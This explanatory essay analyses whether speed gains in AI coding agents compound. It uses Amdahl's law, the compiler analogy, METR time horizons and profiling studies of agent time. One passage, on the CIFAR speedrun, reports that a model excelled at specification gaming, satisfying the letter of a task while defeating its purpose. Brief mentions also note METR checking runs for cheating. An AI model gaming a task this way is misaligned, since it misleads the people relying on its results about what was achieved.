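# Do speed gains in AI coding agents compound? What determines how fast software gets built

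## What would it mean for an agent loop to compound like a compiler pipeline?

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write, change and test software with little step-by-step direction. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the existing code, edits files and runs tests until it has a result to submit. The speed of these agents matters to anyone who pays for software. It also matters for forecasts of AI, since AI companies use coding agents to build their next models and tools.

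Developers can speed up an agent's work by using a better or quicker model, running several agents at once, reusing stored results from earlier work, or improving the software around the model. They often describe these gains as compounding, which can mean two different things. Multiplying gains are separate improvements whose speedups multiply when combined, so three doublings make a task eight times as fast. Feedback gains are improvements that make the next improvement come sooner. A set of tools can have either property without the other.

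### One task, step by step

A language model takes in text and produces more text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It cannot run a command or open a file, and it retains nothing between calls. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, context, memory, checks and stopping rules. The programmer Willison summarizes this in *What is agentic engineering?*: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

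ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop*, which draws on interviews with OpenAI engineers, follows Codex through a request to find a fault in a checkout page, patch it and run the tests. The harness first assembles its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the developer's request, and sends them to OpenAI's servers. A service there checks the request and converts the text into tokens. The model processes those tokens and generates new ones that form a tool call, a structured request for an action, in this case to search the code for "checkout timeout". The harness recognizes the call, runs the search in a sandbox (an environment that limits the damage a command can do), adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the servers.

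That is one turn of the agent loop. On later turns, the model might call tools to open a file the search found, change a line, and run the tests, returning to the code if a test fails. The loop ends when the model produces a closing summary instead of another tool call. Heavy tasks can in theory take more than 100 turns, according to ByteByteGo, so small delays add up. Even in a task with 30 model calls, one extra second per call adds about half a minute.

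An agent can also start other agents to do part of its work. In *Loop Engineering*, the engineer Osmani (2026) writes that Codex runs these sub-agents in parallel and combines their results into one answer. Often, one agent explores the code, another makes the change, and a third checks it against the specification. Some developers now put this whole process inside another loop. *The Coming Loop* describes harnesses that take tasks from a queue, let an agent work until it stops, and then check whether the task is finished or needs another session.

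### Five measures of time

"Faster" can refer to at least five quantities here. The table sets them out, with invented figures for the checkout repair.

| Measure | What it counts | Checkout repair |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | How long a skilled person needs for the same task | 2 hours |
| Task time | Clock time from the agent receiving the task to handing in its result | 20 minutes |
| Throughput | Results per hour, from however many agents are running | 18 patches an hour from six agents |
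| Delivery time | Clock time from deciding on a change to having it in use, with specification, review, testing and release | 3 days |
| Time horizon | Length of task, in skilled human time, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50% | None: it describes an agent, not a task |

Time horizon measures how hard a task an agent can complete, judged by how long the task takes people, and not how fast the agent works. METR, a research group that tests AI models, explains the calculation in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to that human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. An agent whose horizon has doubled can finish harder tasks, but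 it may be faster or slower than before on easy ones. METR does not publish how long agents take, because the times vary greatly with the provider and the setup, but it reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. One reason is that agents take fewer actions, often writing in one go what a person would write in several attempts.

Extra agents can also raise throughput without shortening any single task. Six agents working on six separate faults finish six times as many repairs, but each repair still takes 20 minutes. METR makes the related point that a thousand one-hour math problems do not amount to a thousand-hour task, because many workers could divide them up. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) connects this to Gustafson's law, a 1988 observation that users of parallel computers can use extra processors to do more work in the same time, instead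 of the same work in less. A firm with a long list of small, independent faults may care only about throughput, but a firm waiting for one difficult change needs that change finished sooner, and extra agents may not help with that.

### The comparison with compilers

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Coding agents as the new compilers*, Dash (2026) compares agents to compilers because both hide a layer of work. Most programmers stopped reading the compiler's output long ago, and Dash expects teams to stop reading the agent's code too. This comparison is about abstraction, and claims about speed tend to be less precise. In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani lists "four compounding reasons" to use several agents (parallel work, specialization, isolation and learning from session to session) and credits three parallel agents with three times the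 throughput, but doesn't work out how the four reasons would combine.

A stricter version of the claim, which is easier to test, is that improvements to an agent loop behave like stages of a compiler pipeline, each working on the output of the one before. If so, the speedups from better models, parallel sub-agents, stored patterns and better harnesses would multiply, and task times would fall many-fold.

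An agent loop resembles a compiler pipeline in some ways. A compiler works in passes that rewrite the program to do the same thing more efficiently, and one pass often makes further improvements possible in another. Copying a short function into the place that uses it may reveal that a calculation always gives the same answer. A later pass can then replace the calculation with the answer, and another can delete the unused code. Build systems also reuse earlier results. An incremental build recompiles only the files affected by an edit, much as an agent can avoid rereading text it has already processed. Compilers can also be used to build improved versions of themselves. Programmers commonly write a compiler in the language it compiles, use the old version to compile the new one, and then have the new version compile itself. An agent that writes code for its own harness is in a similar position.

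A compiler pass must preserve the program's meaning, so engineers can stack dozens of passes and still trust the result. Agents start from an incomplete description and fill in the gaps. *Claude is not a compiler*, a post from the virtual machine host exe.dev, calls the comparison a "category error" for a different reason. A compiler handles only the step from source code to binary, while an agent can work at every level from strategy down to machine code, which the author counts in the agent's favor. But the author also had several agents build the same server for internet domain names, and found that they had made many important decisions without asking and had made them differently, including what to do when a database rollback rewrites a history that the design treats as permanent. A speedup is the old time divided by the new time *for the same result*, so with agents the new time has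 to include the time somebody spends checking that the result is the same.

### What compilers themselves gained

In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed, half in jest, that advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years. This plays on Moore's law, under which the capacity of computer chips doubles every 18 to 24 months. *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) explains that if a program runs about four times faster with compiler optimizations on than off, and compiler research has gone on for 36 years, then that research has doubled program speed twice, or once every 18 years.

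Scott ran the experiment on a standard set of benchmark programs. Optimization made the integer programs, which resemble everyday software, 3.3 times faster on average. Over 45 years of research, that is just under 3% a year, or one doubling every 26 years, while hardware was improving by about 60% a year. Scientific programs, which do mostly floating-point arithmetic, became 8.1 times faster on average, and two of them about 17 times faster. The integer figure is probably a little low, because the compiler still made some simple improvements with optimization switched off. The floating-point figure is less reliable, because Scott compiled the slow versions with the free GNU Fortran compiler but took the fast figures from the computer's manufacturer, Compaq. Part of the measured speedup may therefore come from the difference between compilers.

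A smaller test in a 2022 blog post, also titled *On Proebsting's Law*, points the same way. It compared two versions of the compiler LLVM released ten years apart, a period over which Proebsting's rate predicts a 1.5x gain. The newer version produced code that ran 10–20% faster, but took about twice as long to compile with optimizations on. The test was one evening's work on a single library that its author had already tuned by hand, which leaves a compiler less to improve.

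These figures suggest that a pipeline of improvements doesn't automatically yield a many-fold gain. Forty passes that each sped a program up by 10% would make it 45 times faster if their gains multiplied. Self-compilation did not change this, because a compiler that has compiled itself may run faster, but a person still has to think of its next optimization.

The comparison is not quite fair to agents, though, because Proebsting's law concerns how fast finished programs run, while the claim about agents concerns how fast somebody can build them. Proebsting himself concluded that researchers should perhaps work on programmer productivity instead. *Yannis's Law*, a reply in the same spirit, proposes that programmer productivity doubles every six years, which would be an eightfold gain in the 18 years that compiler improvements take to double program speed. The figure is meant to provoke rather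 than predict, and nobody has tested it the way Scott tested Proebsting's.

The gains from compiler passes fail to multiply partly because the passes interfere with each other. Compiler engineers call this the phase ordering problem. In an example from *Equality Saturation* (2010), one pass replaces the multiplication i × 5 with a shift and an addition, which is usually faster. But this can prevent a later pass from removing the multiplication from a loop altogether. No sequence of later passes can undo a wrong first choice of this kind. No single order suits every program, and *Evaluating the Effect of the Order of Optimization Passes* (2026) notes that finding the best order is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it for all programs. Compiler makers settle for a fixed order that does well on benchmarks.

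Even the best order of compiler passes can miss a much faster version of a program. *Beyond the Phase Ordering Problem* (Wang, Chen and Wang, 2024) examines a short Linux kernel function that converts a number into separate decimal digits. LLVM's engineers tried every order of their passes on it. None produced an equivalent version that, by a standard analysis tool's estimate, would run nearly four times faster on x86 processors, though only 10% faster on another type. Reaching that version requires first making the function slower, but each pass makes only changes that speed the program up. Something similar could happen in an agent loop. If each component is tuned on its own, a change that slows one step but removes the need for three later ones would look like a loss.

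### When speedups multiply

The arithmetic for improving one part of a process is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who set it out in 1967:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, s is the speedup within that share, and S is the speedup of the whole. If p is one half, S can never reach 2, however large s becomes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design: if writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time, a tool that writes it 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by 1.235x, and an infinitely fast tool by 1.25x. The law also applies to work shared among several agents, where p is the share they can do in parallel. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) found that the law set an upper limit on the speedup of teams of up to five coding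 agents.

When improvements affect several parts that run one after another, the formula for the overall speedup becomes S = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …), where each w is a part's share of the original time and each s is that part's speedup. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) treats this as a weighted harmonic mean, which is a kind of average. The overall speedup therefore can't exceed the largest speedup of any part. Suppose an agent spends 60% of its task time generating text and 40% running tools, and both become twice as fast. The new time is 0.6/2 + 0.4/2 = 0.5 of the old, so the task runs 2x faster. The two speedups don't multiply to 4x because each applies to a different part of the task.

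Speedups multiply when they shorten the same part of a task. Generation time is the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token, so a model that needs half as many tokens, on hardware that produces each token in half the time, cuts generation time to a quarter. In the same example, where generation is 60% of the task, the whole task takes 0.15 + 0.4 = 0.55 of its old time, a speedup of 1.8x. It therefore helps to write task time as a sum of parts, each a product of factors. Improvements to different factors of one part multiply, while the time saved in different parts only adds.

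Two improvements together can speed up a task by more than the product of their separate speedups. In the example task, doubling generation speed alone makes the whole task 1.43x faster, and doubling tool speed alone makes it 1.25x faster. Those speedups multiply to 1.79x, but making both changes gives 2x, because speeding up one part of the task makes the other part a larger share of the remaining time. Measuring improvements one at a time may therefore underestimate their combined effect, as long as they save different minutes.

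That condition can fail. Ren and Wang (2026), in *AgentPRO*, built an actual compiler for agent workflows and tested it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write short programs to do everyday tasks in simulated apps. In one task, the agent has to find a user's four most-played R&B songs. Combining three model requests into one cut that stage of the task from 3.12 to 1.50 seconds, a speedup of slightly more than 2x. The whole task went from 10.48 to 8.65 seconds, a 1.2x speedup, which is about what Amdahl's law predicts for a stage that took 30% of the original time.

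Ren and Wang compared three mechanisms on 115 tasks. One regroups steps before the run, one checks the agent's code during the run, and one draws on records of earlier runs. Used separately, they cut average time by 8.0%, 5.1% and 9.1%. Together they would have cut it by 21% if the savings multiplied, or 22% if the savings fell in different parts of the task, but they cut it by only 7.3%. The runs came from different batches, and the baseline was a single stored run per task, so a gap of a point or two means little, but this shortfall is much larger. Overlap seems the most likely explanation, because the mechanisms draw on one library of rewrites and each alone cut token use by 40–42%, almost exactly as much as all three together.

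In the same experiment, a 42% cut in tokens reduced time by only 7%, so cost savings are a poor guide to time savings. Nearly all the tokens in these runs were text for the model to read, and the provider had already stored its processing of most of that text. Cutting that text saves money but can leave the number of model calls and the amount of new text the model writes almost unchanged.

Amdahl's law limits speed gains most in work that includes people. Suppose a change takes 10 hours, with an agent working for 4 and people spending 6 on specifying, reviewing and releasing it. Now suppose the agent's speed doubles four times, and each doubling applies to all of its work.

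| Doublings | Agent hours | Total hours | Speedup of the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 1x |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 1.25x |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 1.43x |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 1.54x |
| 4 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 1.6x |

The gains multiply to make the agent 16 times faster, but the job is only 1.6x faster and can never reach 1.67x while the 6 human hours remain. The fourth doubling saves 15 minutes. Halving the human hours at that point would save 3 hours and bring the job to 3.1x. The best objection to using Amdahl's law to dismiss agents is that p, the share of the job they accelerate, is not fixed. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that agents increase this share when they also speed up specification, debugging or verification. Steps in real projects can also overlap. The shortest possible time then depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and speeding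 up any step outside it saves no time.

### Gains that feed back

Gains feed back only if today's faster agent also shortens the wait for the next improvement, which the arithmetic so far leaves out. Some developers already see a modest version of this in the notes that agents keep. After each task, an agent can add what it has learned about a project to a file that later agents read, and Osmani, in *Self-Improving Coding Agents*, writes that "each improvement literally makes future improvements easier". The mechanism is plausible, but the notes help by saving agents from working out the same facts again, so once they cover the project there is little left to gain. Repetition can also do cumulative harm. *The Coming Loop* describes agents that respond to every local failure by adding another local safeguard, so the code looks sturdier with each pass but becomes harder to understand.

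Agents that help build better agents would create stronger feedback, and the size of the effect depends on how much of that work they do. Suppose each improvement doubles the speed of agents, and the first takes 12 months to make. If agents did all the work of making the next one, the waits would be 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of improvements would fit inside two years. If agents did 40% of the work, as in the 10-hour job, the waits would be 12, 9.6, 8.4, 7.8 and 7.5 months, and would never drop below 7.2. Both sequences assume that improvements do not get harder to find. In the second, agents keep doubling in speed, but after four improvements further doublings barely shorten the wait, unless agents also take over some of the remaining 60% of the work.

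## How long do agents take on software tasks, and where does the time go?

A coding agent working alone typically takes between five minutes and a little over an hour to submit a result on a benchmark task. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) timed three agents on 354 tasks. To test whether sub-agents help, they had each agent do every task once with sub-agents and once without. The runs without sub-agents show how long each agent takes alone.

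Codex ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Code on Claude Opus 5 and Kimi Code on Kimi K3, all as of July 2026. Li and colleagues requested the highest reasoning effort, which makes a model write more intermediate text before it acts, so lower settings would probably be faster. The table gives the mean minutes per task, with the share of tasks fully solved in brackets.

| Benchmark | Task | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
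|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix one fault in an existing project | 4.5 (71%) | 17.5 (83%) | 11.5 (77%) |
| RepoZero | Rebuild Python or C code in another language | 6.3 (40%) | 29.0 (43%) | 17.1 (37%) |
| NL2Repo | Build a project from a written description | 9.4 (35%) | 34.3 (58%) | 18.4 (58%) |
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a program from its manual and a working copy | 23.4 (0%) | 38.7 (0%) | 40.1 (0%) |
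| LoopsBench | Make a long series of dependent changes | 17.7 (21%) | 74.8 (7%) | 52.7 (25%) |

These means include failed runs and runs cut short by time limits. The paper describes a ProgramBench task with a 40-minute limit. Claude Code and Kimi Code averaged 38.7 and 40.1 minutes on ProgramBench, so those averages probably reflect the limit more than the agents' speed. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released new models since July.

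The number of steps an agent takes is a poor guide to how long it will take. On the SWE-bench bugs, Codex ran 53 shell commands per task and Claude Code ran 19, but Codex finished in about a quarter of the time. Codex averaged one command every 5 seconds, compared with one every 54 seconds for Claude Code. Claude Code can also read and edit files without the shell, and this count probably leaves out those steps.

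Task size is not a much better guide to how long an agent will take. A SWE-bench fix usually takes a few dozen lines of code, while a LoopsBench task can require 26,800. Codex spent only about four times as long on LoopsBench, but it also solved far fewer of the tasks. An agent can hand in a bad result quickly, so task time alone doesn't show how hard a task it can handle.

### Time horizons measure difficulty

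METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced, addresses that question. The average of human times behind it is a geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. METR runs each agent six times per task and checks the runs for cheating. The fitted curve is logistic and can be written as:

P = 1 / (1 + (m/h)^b)

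P is the agent's chance of success, m is the time a skilled person needs, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

The formula does not include the agent's own running time. An agent that takes ten minutes on a two-hour task gets the same horizon as one that takes five hours, if they succeed equally often and neither hits METR's limits on time and tokens.

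Agents' horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November 2026 and adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, the update found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate.

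The newest time horizons are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the test suite. At the time, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. By June, METR (2026) could not set an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's time horizon using 38 of its hardest software tasks. The November update adds harder tasks, but many of their human times are estimates.

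*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people. A horizon of one 40-hour work week could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

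Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

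A bigger doubt is whether horizons carry over to work without clear, fast feedback. Developers train models heavily on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and most of METR's original tasks could be checked this way too. The new tasks include some that require judgment, such as designing tests of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the models' test designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still saw progress on this task, rating the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

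Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with OpenAI's data on its employees' real work. Naam estimates that the best models on September 1 had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. This is 133 times the figure from inside OpenAI, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from an index of other benchmark scores, not from a METR measurement. When Naam compares estimates for the same model, the gap is smaller but still large, at 33 times. Agents could therefore have a horizon of a work week on tidy, checkable tasks and a much shorter one on the tasks that developers actually assign.

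### Agents and people on the same task

METR would be the natural source for directly comparing agents' speed with people's, but it does not publish agents' times, so calculating a ratio requires assuming the agent's time. In the invented checkout repair, the agent takes 20 minutes and a person takes 2 hours, so the agent is 6 times faster.

That ratio depends a lot on the person. METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project. A developer who knows the checkout code well might fix the fault in 40 minutes, which would cut the agent's speed advantage to 2x. METR's human times also leave out failed attempts, which makes people look better in the comparison. ErnestScribbler found that counting those failures raises the models' time horizons by 28–47%.

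### Where the minutes go

An agent spends its time generating text, reading context, running tools, waiting on networks, and redoing work that failed. The proportions vary widely across profiling studies. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, *JS²* (2026) attributes 99.87% of the time to the model, because the small programs it writes run almost instantly. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) puts the model's share at 71–98% across several benchmarks. But in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), running tools took 54–73% of the time, depending on the model.

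These results can all be right because the split between model time and execution time depends on how much code the agent has to run and how fast the model is. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, agents had a fixed amount of clock time and spent most of it running code. One model, Qwen-35B, generated 127 tokens per second and took 7.2 steps a minute, so each step lasted about 8.3 seconds. The model took 2.4 of those seconds. By Amdahl's law, even an instantaneous model would make those runs only 1.4x faster, whereas a model twice as fast would halve the time on the MBPP exercises.

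*AgentCgroup* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown for coding work, covering 144 tasks. On average, the model took 40–45% of the total time and tools took 13–24%. The remaining 31–48% was spent starting both the container (the isolated environment in which the agent works) and the agent. A profile that begins at the agent's first step would miss this startup time, which matters most to companies that open a new container for every task and much less to a developer who keeps one session open all day. Excluding startup, the share of time spent on tools ranged from 0% to 86% across tasks.

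Within the model's share of the time, generating text takes much longer than reading it, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to generate them one at a time. According to Li and colleagues, Codex used 1.34 million tokens per SWE-bench task in an average of 4.5 minutes. Generating that many at Qwen-35B's speed would take nearly three hours, so Codex must have read almost all of them, and quickly. Much of that text is the same conversation sent again at each step.

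Some of the time recorded as generation is spent waiting. *JS²* found that as more agents share the same processors, queueing replaces generation as the largest part of the model's time. A profile based on time stamps can't separate queueing from generation. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* counts all the time before the model's response arrives as generation, including any time spent in a queue or crossing the network. An agent may therefore run more slowly at busy times even if the model, harness and task stay the same.

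Tests are the largest part of tool time. In *AgentCgroup*, they took 73% of the time spent on shell commands when the agent used Anthropic's small Haiku model and 45% when it used a GLM model, while package installation took about 10%. A small share of slow calls accounts for most tool time. *TraceLab* (2026), which analyzed tool calls by Claude and Codex, found that 70% of Claude's calls finished in under a second, but these made up less than 1% of its tool time. Calls of over a minute were 4.9% of the total and took 92% of the time. The pattern was weaker for Codex, with 3.1% of calls taking 61% of the time. A faster test suite could therefore save a lot of time, whereas doubling the speed of file searches would save almost none.

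The harness also adds a little time. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found that coordination and other processing outside the model and its tools took up to 9% of task time. Tools took between 13% and 48%, with the highest share on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work.

Waits for outside services are easiest to see in tasks other than coding. *SPORK* (2026) found that tool calls took 19% of the time on GAIA, which involves web searches, and 37% on BrowseComp, which involves searching the web and opening pages. The median wait on BrowseComp was 1.2 seconds, but one call in twenty took 70 seconds or more. Coding agents face similar delays when they download packages or documentation, though profiles of coding work usually count these as tool time.

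### What failed attempts cost

A breakdown by component also hides repeated work. *Speculative Forking* (Shi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent preparing to run the tests of frostdb, a database written in the programming language Go. The agent's environment lacked Go's tools, but the agent discovered this only when the setup failed after 19.3 minutes. Installing Go and trying again took another 9.1 minutes. The failed attempt took about two-thirds of the total time, although a profiler would record most of it as ordinary tool time. Shi and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it is probably worse than average.

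METR's own evaluations have the same problem on a larger scale. About 1,000 agent runs should in theory take a day, but crashes, broken tasks and human review of suspicious results typically extend the process to at least one to two weeks.

The expected cost of failure follows from a short calculation. Let t be the average time per attempt and p the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose that attempts are independent, and that somebody or something detects each failure, so that the agent can start again. The expected time E is then one attempt plus, with probability 1 − p, the expected time of starting over:

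E = t + (1 − p)E, which gives E = t/p

An agent that takes 20 minutes per attempt and succeeds half the time needs 40 minutes on average to succeed. In the checkout example, this cuts its lead over the newcomer from 6x to 3x. If each attempt takes t minutes plus c minutes to check, and succeeds with probability p, the expected time is (t + c)/p. With 10 minutes of checking per attempt, the total is an hour and the lead falls to 2x.

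Dividing Li and colleagues' mean times by the success rates gives the agent time spent per solved task, including time on failed attempts. This holds for the whole set of tasks even if attempts are not independent. On SWE-bench Verified, Codex took 6.3 minutes per solved task, Kimi Code 15 and Claude Code 21. On LoopsBench, Codex took 83 minutes, Kimi Code 3.5 hours and Claude Code 17.5 hours. The 17.5-hour figure is shaky because Claude Code solved only 2 of the 28 tasks, and one more success would have brought it below 12 hours.

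These figures do not mean that an agent would solve any given task if it kept trying for that long. Codex solved 71 of the 100 SWE-bench tasks without sub-agents and 71 with them. Each set of runs solved nine tasks that the other did not, so together they solved 80. If the two attempts at each task had been independent, they would have solved about 92 on average. The second attempt was not an exact repeat, since Codex could use sub-agents, but the shortfall suggests that some tasks were beyond its ability.

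METR's data show this more directly. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task had a 50% chance of success, three attempts per task would solve 62.5% of all the tasks, while the simple formula, with an average success rate of 50%, predicts 87.5%. With more attempts, the share solved would approach a limit of two-thirds.

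The other assumption, that somebody detects each failure, is reasonable when the project has good tests. It is much less reasonable for the judgment tasks in METR's update, where an expert may need longer to evaluate a result than the agent took to produce it. An agent that stops after an unnoticed failure also has a short task time, but that time leaves out the work somebody else must do later to fix the failure.

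The retry formula also connects an agent's horizon to its speed. If METR's curve gave the chance of success on each individual task, the expected time would be t × (1 + (m/h)^b). An agent would need two attempts on average for a task as long as its horizon. With b = 1, doubling the horizon would reduce that to 1.5 attempts, making the agent a third faster even if each attempt took just as long. Doubling it again would reduce the average to 1.25. On tasks far shorter than the horizon, the agent already succeeds nearly every time, so a better model can save time only by making each attempt faster.

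## How much time do better and faster models save?

A new model can shorten a task by taking fewer wrong turns, taking fewer steps, writing fewer tokens per step, generating each token faster, or needing less correction from people. For an agent working alone, the retry formula expands to:

E = N × (k/r + u) / p

An attempt takes N steps. In each step, the model writes k tokens at r tokens per second, and tools and other waits take time u. As before, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and E is the expected time to a correct result.

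Halving N halves the time for the whole attempt, because removing a step also removes its tool call. Halving k or doubling r shortens only the model's part of that time, and doing both cuts that part to a quarter. The gain from a higher success rate multiplies with all of these. E excludes the hours people spend correcting the agent, so a faster model doesn't reduce those hours unless it also makes fewer mistakes.

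Wrong turns have no separate symbol. A mistake that the agent recovers from adds steps, which raises N, and a mistake that it never recovers from lowers p. Counting "fewer wrong turns" and "fewer steps" as separate gains may therefore count the same minutes twice.

Suppose a new model goes through four rounds of edits instead of six, makes 10% fewer tool calls, and writes 40% less text. If the old model spent 60% of its time generating text and 40% running tools, the new one would take 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the time, a speedup of 1.39x. This assumes that both models generate text at the same speed. If the new one took 1.78 times as long per token, the gain would disappear. Multiplying the separate speedups of 1.5x, 1.11x and 1.67x would give 2.8x, but that counts the same savings more than once if, as is likely, the model wrote less and called fewer tools because it went through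 fewer rounds of edits.

Higher success rates also save time. Sobel (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 solved 71% of 26 hard coding tasks on the first try, compared with 53% for Fable 5.1, mainly because far fewer runs broke down partway through. If attempts took equally long with both models, the agent time per solved task would fall by a factor of 0.71/0.53, or 1.34. The difference is about five tasks, so the true factor could easily be much smaller or larger.

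### METR's fixed-task pilot

These calculations leave out the person working with the agent. The most direct evidence that includes that person comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment published on November 30. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Everyone had eight hours of active human time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data.) Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

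In ordinary use, developers tend to give a new model harder jobs than they gave the old one, which hides its advantage, and the most skilled developers may adopt the new model first, which makes that advantage look larger than it is. The design removes both biases by assigning models at random and fixing the task, though chance differences between the developers assigned to each model can still affect the results.

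The 1.8x is a saving in human effort, which may differ from the saving in task time. If a participant starts a long run and goes to lunch, that time presumably doesn't count as active human time, though the agent is still working. Fable 5 could therefore have cut the human hours to 4.4 while the agent worked for longer than before.

The figure also depends on the result METR chose to measure time to. If the Opus 4.6 users had made all their progress by the sixth hour and then got stuck, Fable 5's 4.4 hours would compare with six hours of useful work, and the speedup would be 1.4x. No speedup can be calculated for a result that Opus 4.6 users could never reach.

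Something like this happened when models worked without people on a similar problem, training a small image classifier as quickly as possible. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that two models older than Fable, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, got most of their gains by cutting the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, which shortens training by 7–14%. Fable found new ideas that the older models might not have found with more hours of trimming. As the post's title indicates, Fable also excelled at specification gaming, satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose, and time saved that way doesn't count as a speedup.

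The task, speeding up a script, is also easy to check, so the 1.8x may not carry over to tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR presents the work as an unpolished research note that had less review than its main publications.

### More thinking per step

Stronger models often reason for longer before they act. Developers can limit this with an effort setting. Claude Opus 5, for example, has five levels, from low to max, with high as the default. In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 at both extremes on its nine-benchmark index, a quarter of which is coding. The model scored 35 at low effort and 58 at max, but the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04.

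Cost was a poor guide to time in the AppWorld experiment, but almost all the tokens there were text for the model to read. At max effort, Opus 5.5 writes a lot. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* reports that it wrote 260 million tokens on an earlier version of the index, about three times the median for comparable models. At $20 per million, those tokens cost $5,200, or 60% of the test's $8,708 total. If the share is the same on the new index, Opus 5.5 writes about $6 worth of tokens per task at max effort. At low effort it writes at most $0.98 worth, so max effort means generating at least six times as much text.

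Measured times are consistent with this. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports Artificial Analysis's measurements of Fable 5.2, which led the index in November. The model scored 65 but averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and users waited more than four minutes for the first token of an answer. O'Shei concludes that it suits overnight jobs better than work that someone is waiting for.

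Newer models aren't necessarily slower at the same work. Anthropic says in *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* that Fable 5 spends more time thinking than its other models, but that at lower effort it often matched or beat earlier models at their highest effort. Anthropic is describing its own product, and "often" is imprecise. Still, the comparison shows why people can disagree about whether a model is faster. It may save time at equal quality, but it takes longer at its best quality. Models with similar scores can also differ in cost. In Artificial Analysis's October results, GPT-6.1 Sol came within 4 points of Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost.

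Lowering effort is riskier on hard tasks. When Artificial Analysis replaced some benchmarks in its index with harder ones, the gap between scores at low and max effort grew from 20 to 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Long runs are weaker evidence that a model is slow, because people give stronger models bigger jobs. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick (2026) describes Fable 5 working for up to a dozen hours on specifications several pages long. In *Vibe Check*, Parrott and Shipper (2026) remember the first Fable as slow and call its successor, Fable 5.1, fast, but they also ran Fable 5.1 for days at a time.

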